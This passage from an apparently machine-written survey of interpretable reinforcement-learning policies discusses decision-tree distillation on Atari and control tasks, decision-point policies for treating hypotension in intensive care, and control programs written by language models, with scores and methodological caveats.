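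Kohler and colleagues then trained a random forest to predict time per action and size from seven attributes of each task. The number of state features accounted for 81% of the total importance in predicting time per action and 36% in predicting size. The next most important attribute for size, at 17%, was how far the original network's score exceeded the score needed to solve the task. This suggests that tasks with many features rarely have readable policies, but there are several reasons to doubt that the number of features is the cause.

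The 40,000 policies come from only 16 tasks, so the forest had 16 different sets of attributes to learn from. Thirteen of the tasks have at most 24 features. The other three, all Atari games, have at least 180, but they differ from the control tasks in many other ways. The forest therefore can't separate the effect of the number of features from the effects of those other differences.

Part of the relationship also comes from the number of weights. A linear policy has one weight for every combination of feature and action, which makes 120 for Pong and 3,240 for Seaquest, which has 18 actions. A policy with more weights takes longer to compute, even if most of them are unnecessary. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't study policies that use only a few of the features.

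The search was also much less thorough on the four Atari games, where it failed. It covered about 100 policies per game, compared with more than 4,000 for each control task. The researchers fitted the trees greedily with CART and limited their size, so they could easily have missed a better tree. One of Delfosse and colleagues' guided agents averaged 2,411 on Seaquest, above the 2,000 points that Kohler and colleagues required. The two studies may have used different game settings, and it is unclear whether the score belongs to the final tree or to the network it was trained to copy. But the agent scored only 1,055 before an expert selected its concepts, so a failure with one description of the game is weak evidence about others.

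Greedy copies can also be much larger than necessary. Ringer and Tokic allowed their copied trees up to 1,024 leaves, then pruned them. They removed the questions that the policy reached least often, ran the smaller tree, and undid the change if the reward fell too far. On Lunar Lander with continuous controls, a tree with 1,024 leaves scored 237 on average. After pruning, a tree with 32 leaves still scored 206, just above the 200 points that count as solving the task. Scores varied widely from landing to landing, and some of the trees in between did worse, so the exact figures are uncertain.

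### Deciding only where doctors disagree

A policy can also be shortened by having it make fewer decisions. For example, Zhang, Wang and colleagues restricted an intensive-care policy to situations in which doctors had treated similar patients differently (*Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment*, 2021, cited by Rudin and colleagues, 2021).

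They used hospital records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure, 11,739 of them for training. At any time, doctors could give fluids, give drugs that narrow the blood vessels, give both or do nothing. The method works as follows:

1. Learn which measurements best predict the doctors' choices, and use them to calculate how similar two patients' conditions are.
2. For each recorded condition, find the most similar ones. A treatment is a valid option if at least 20 of these patients received it.
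3. If there is more than one valid option, mark the condition as a decision point.
4. Group similar decision points together, and calculate the best valid treatment for each group.

This produced 33 groups, compared with 750 states in earlier work on intensive care that grouped patients without considering differences in treatment. Clinicians could review the whole policy and judge whether each recommendation made sense or might reflect a misleading pattern in the records.

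The researchers couldn't try the policy on patients, so they estimated its performance by giving more weight to recorded cases in which doctors happened to follow it. On a scale where higher is better, the policy scored about −0.93 and the doctors −1.11. This is weak evidence of an improvement. Doctors may have treated two patients differently because of something they saw at the bedside, and if the records don't mention it, the algorithm can't distinguish them. The method also can't correct a mistake that all doctors make, because it is limited to treatments that they used.

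In this approach, the simplification comes from the doctors' past decisions, so nobody has to write down rules or relations. It also limits risk, because the policy recommends only treatments that doctors have already used in similar cases. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea further with an algorithm that departs from the doctors' usual practice only where there are plenty of data. The paper proves a limit on how much worse than that practice the algorithm can be, and the limit doesn't loosen as the number of possible states grows.

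### Programs written by language models

Large language models can now do part of the work that Verma and colleagues left to an expert. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) notes that earlier methods needed a carefully designed language or template, while a language model can write a policy in an ordinary programming language. It adds that language models are poor at choosing the numbers in such a program, so it tunes those numbers with a separate search.

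In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write Python programs that play three Atari games from OCAtari's object lists. After each round of play, the model used a record of the round to revise the program. The table compares the best programs with networks trained by two standard methods, DQN and PPO.

| Game | Program | DQN | PPO | Human | Lines of code |
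|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 19 | 15 | 131 |
| Breakout | 353 | 302 | 443 | 30 | 125 |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 | 1,383 | 939 | 1,669 | 146 |

The programs did about as well as the networks, but they had more human help. People divided each program into functions, described what each function should do and wrote starting code. For Space Invaders, this code was 117 lines long. For Breakout, they suggested digging a tunnel through the bricks. They also wrote feedback for different levels of performance. When the model received only the rewards from short stretches of play, its Pong program never scored more than 7.

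Breakout is further evidence that the number of features is a poor test of whether a readable policy exists. In Kohler and colleagues' evaluation, it had 452 features, more than any other task, and a policy needed 30 points to solve it. The program scored more than ten times that in 125 lines. Most of the objects are bricks, and a program can handle them all in a short loop, whereas a tree has to test each brick's features separately. Unfolding would make such a loop look long, even though a person can read it quickly.

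*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) used less human guidance. The language model received the object lists, the available actions and a general statement of its task, and could revise its program up to 20 times. On Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, its programs scored higher than PPO networks trained for 20 million steps. They scored lower on Pong, Breakout and Freeway.

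One revision of the Pong program is easy to follow. An early version steered towards the ball's current height, often arrived late and lost by eight points. The model changed the target to

ball's height + 5 × ball's vertical speed,

which is where the ball will be five steps later if it doesn't bounce. It also let the paddle stop within four pixels of the target instead of eight. If the ball is at 100 and moving down by three pixels per step, the new target is 115. The next version won by 18 points, after seven calls to the language model and about 25,000 steps of play.

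These scores may slightly overstate how well the programs play, because Ahmed and colleagues report the best game in each run. Revisions often made a program worse, and 72% of the games scored below the best result so far. The language model's training data probably also included text about these games, so the model might do less well on an unfamiliar task. Some experiments also make the games more predictable. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026) turned off the random repetition of actions in eight Atari games because this made the code easier to improve.

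For simulated robots, Ahmed and colleagues had the language model write features instead of a whole policy. Some features rise and fall regularly over time, which helps coordinate a walking rhythm. They then set how strongly each feature affects each joint, using the random search that Mania and colleagues had used for linear policies. The features have clear meanings, but the policy is still a matrix of weights, and a large matrix would be as hard to understand as the linear policy for Walker.

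Language models have also written policies for other kinds of task. In *AutoHarness* (2026), a small language model wrote complete programs for 16 single-player text games. Compared with GPT-5.2, a much larger model that reasoned about each move, the programs did better on three games, worse on five and equally well on eight. The programs cost almost nothing to run. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Code-Space Response Oracles* that programs written by a language model were competitive with standard methods when several agents played against each other.

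It is less certain whether people can understand the programs. Kuang and colleagues' Pong program has a cyclomatic complexity of 16, meaning it has 16 independent paths through the code, about as many as a tree with 16 leaves. The tree that VIPER needed to win every point in Pong had 385 leaves. A programmer could read the program's 131 lines in one sitting, but it also calculates intermediate quantities, such as where the ball will go, and Lage and colleagues found that new intermediate concepts slowed readers down more than longer rule sets did. Kuang and colleagues measured the length and complexity of their programs but did not test whether people could predict what the programs would do.

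Programs can also become too large to understand easily. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs for scheduling jobs, therefore limits them to a depth of four, although deeper programs can perform better. It also uses a language model to explain a program in words. The explanation may contain mistakes, but a reader can check it against the program, which isn't possible with a neural network.

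In the Atari studies, language models removed the need for an expert to design a programming language or, in Ahmed and colleagues' case, to suggest a strategy. Somebody still had to turn the screen into named objects with positions and speeds, and the studies used OCAtari for this.
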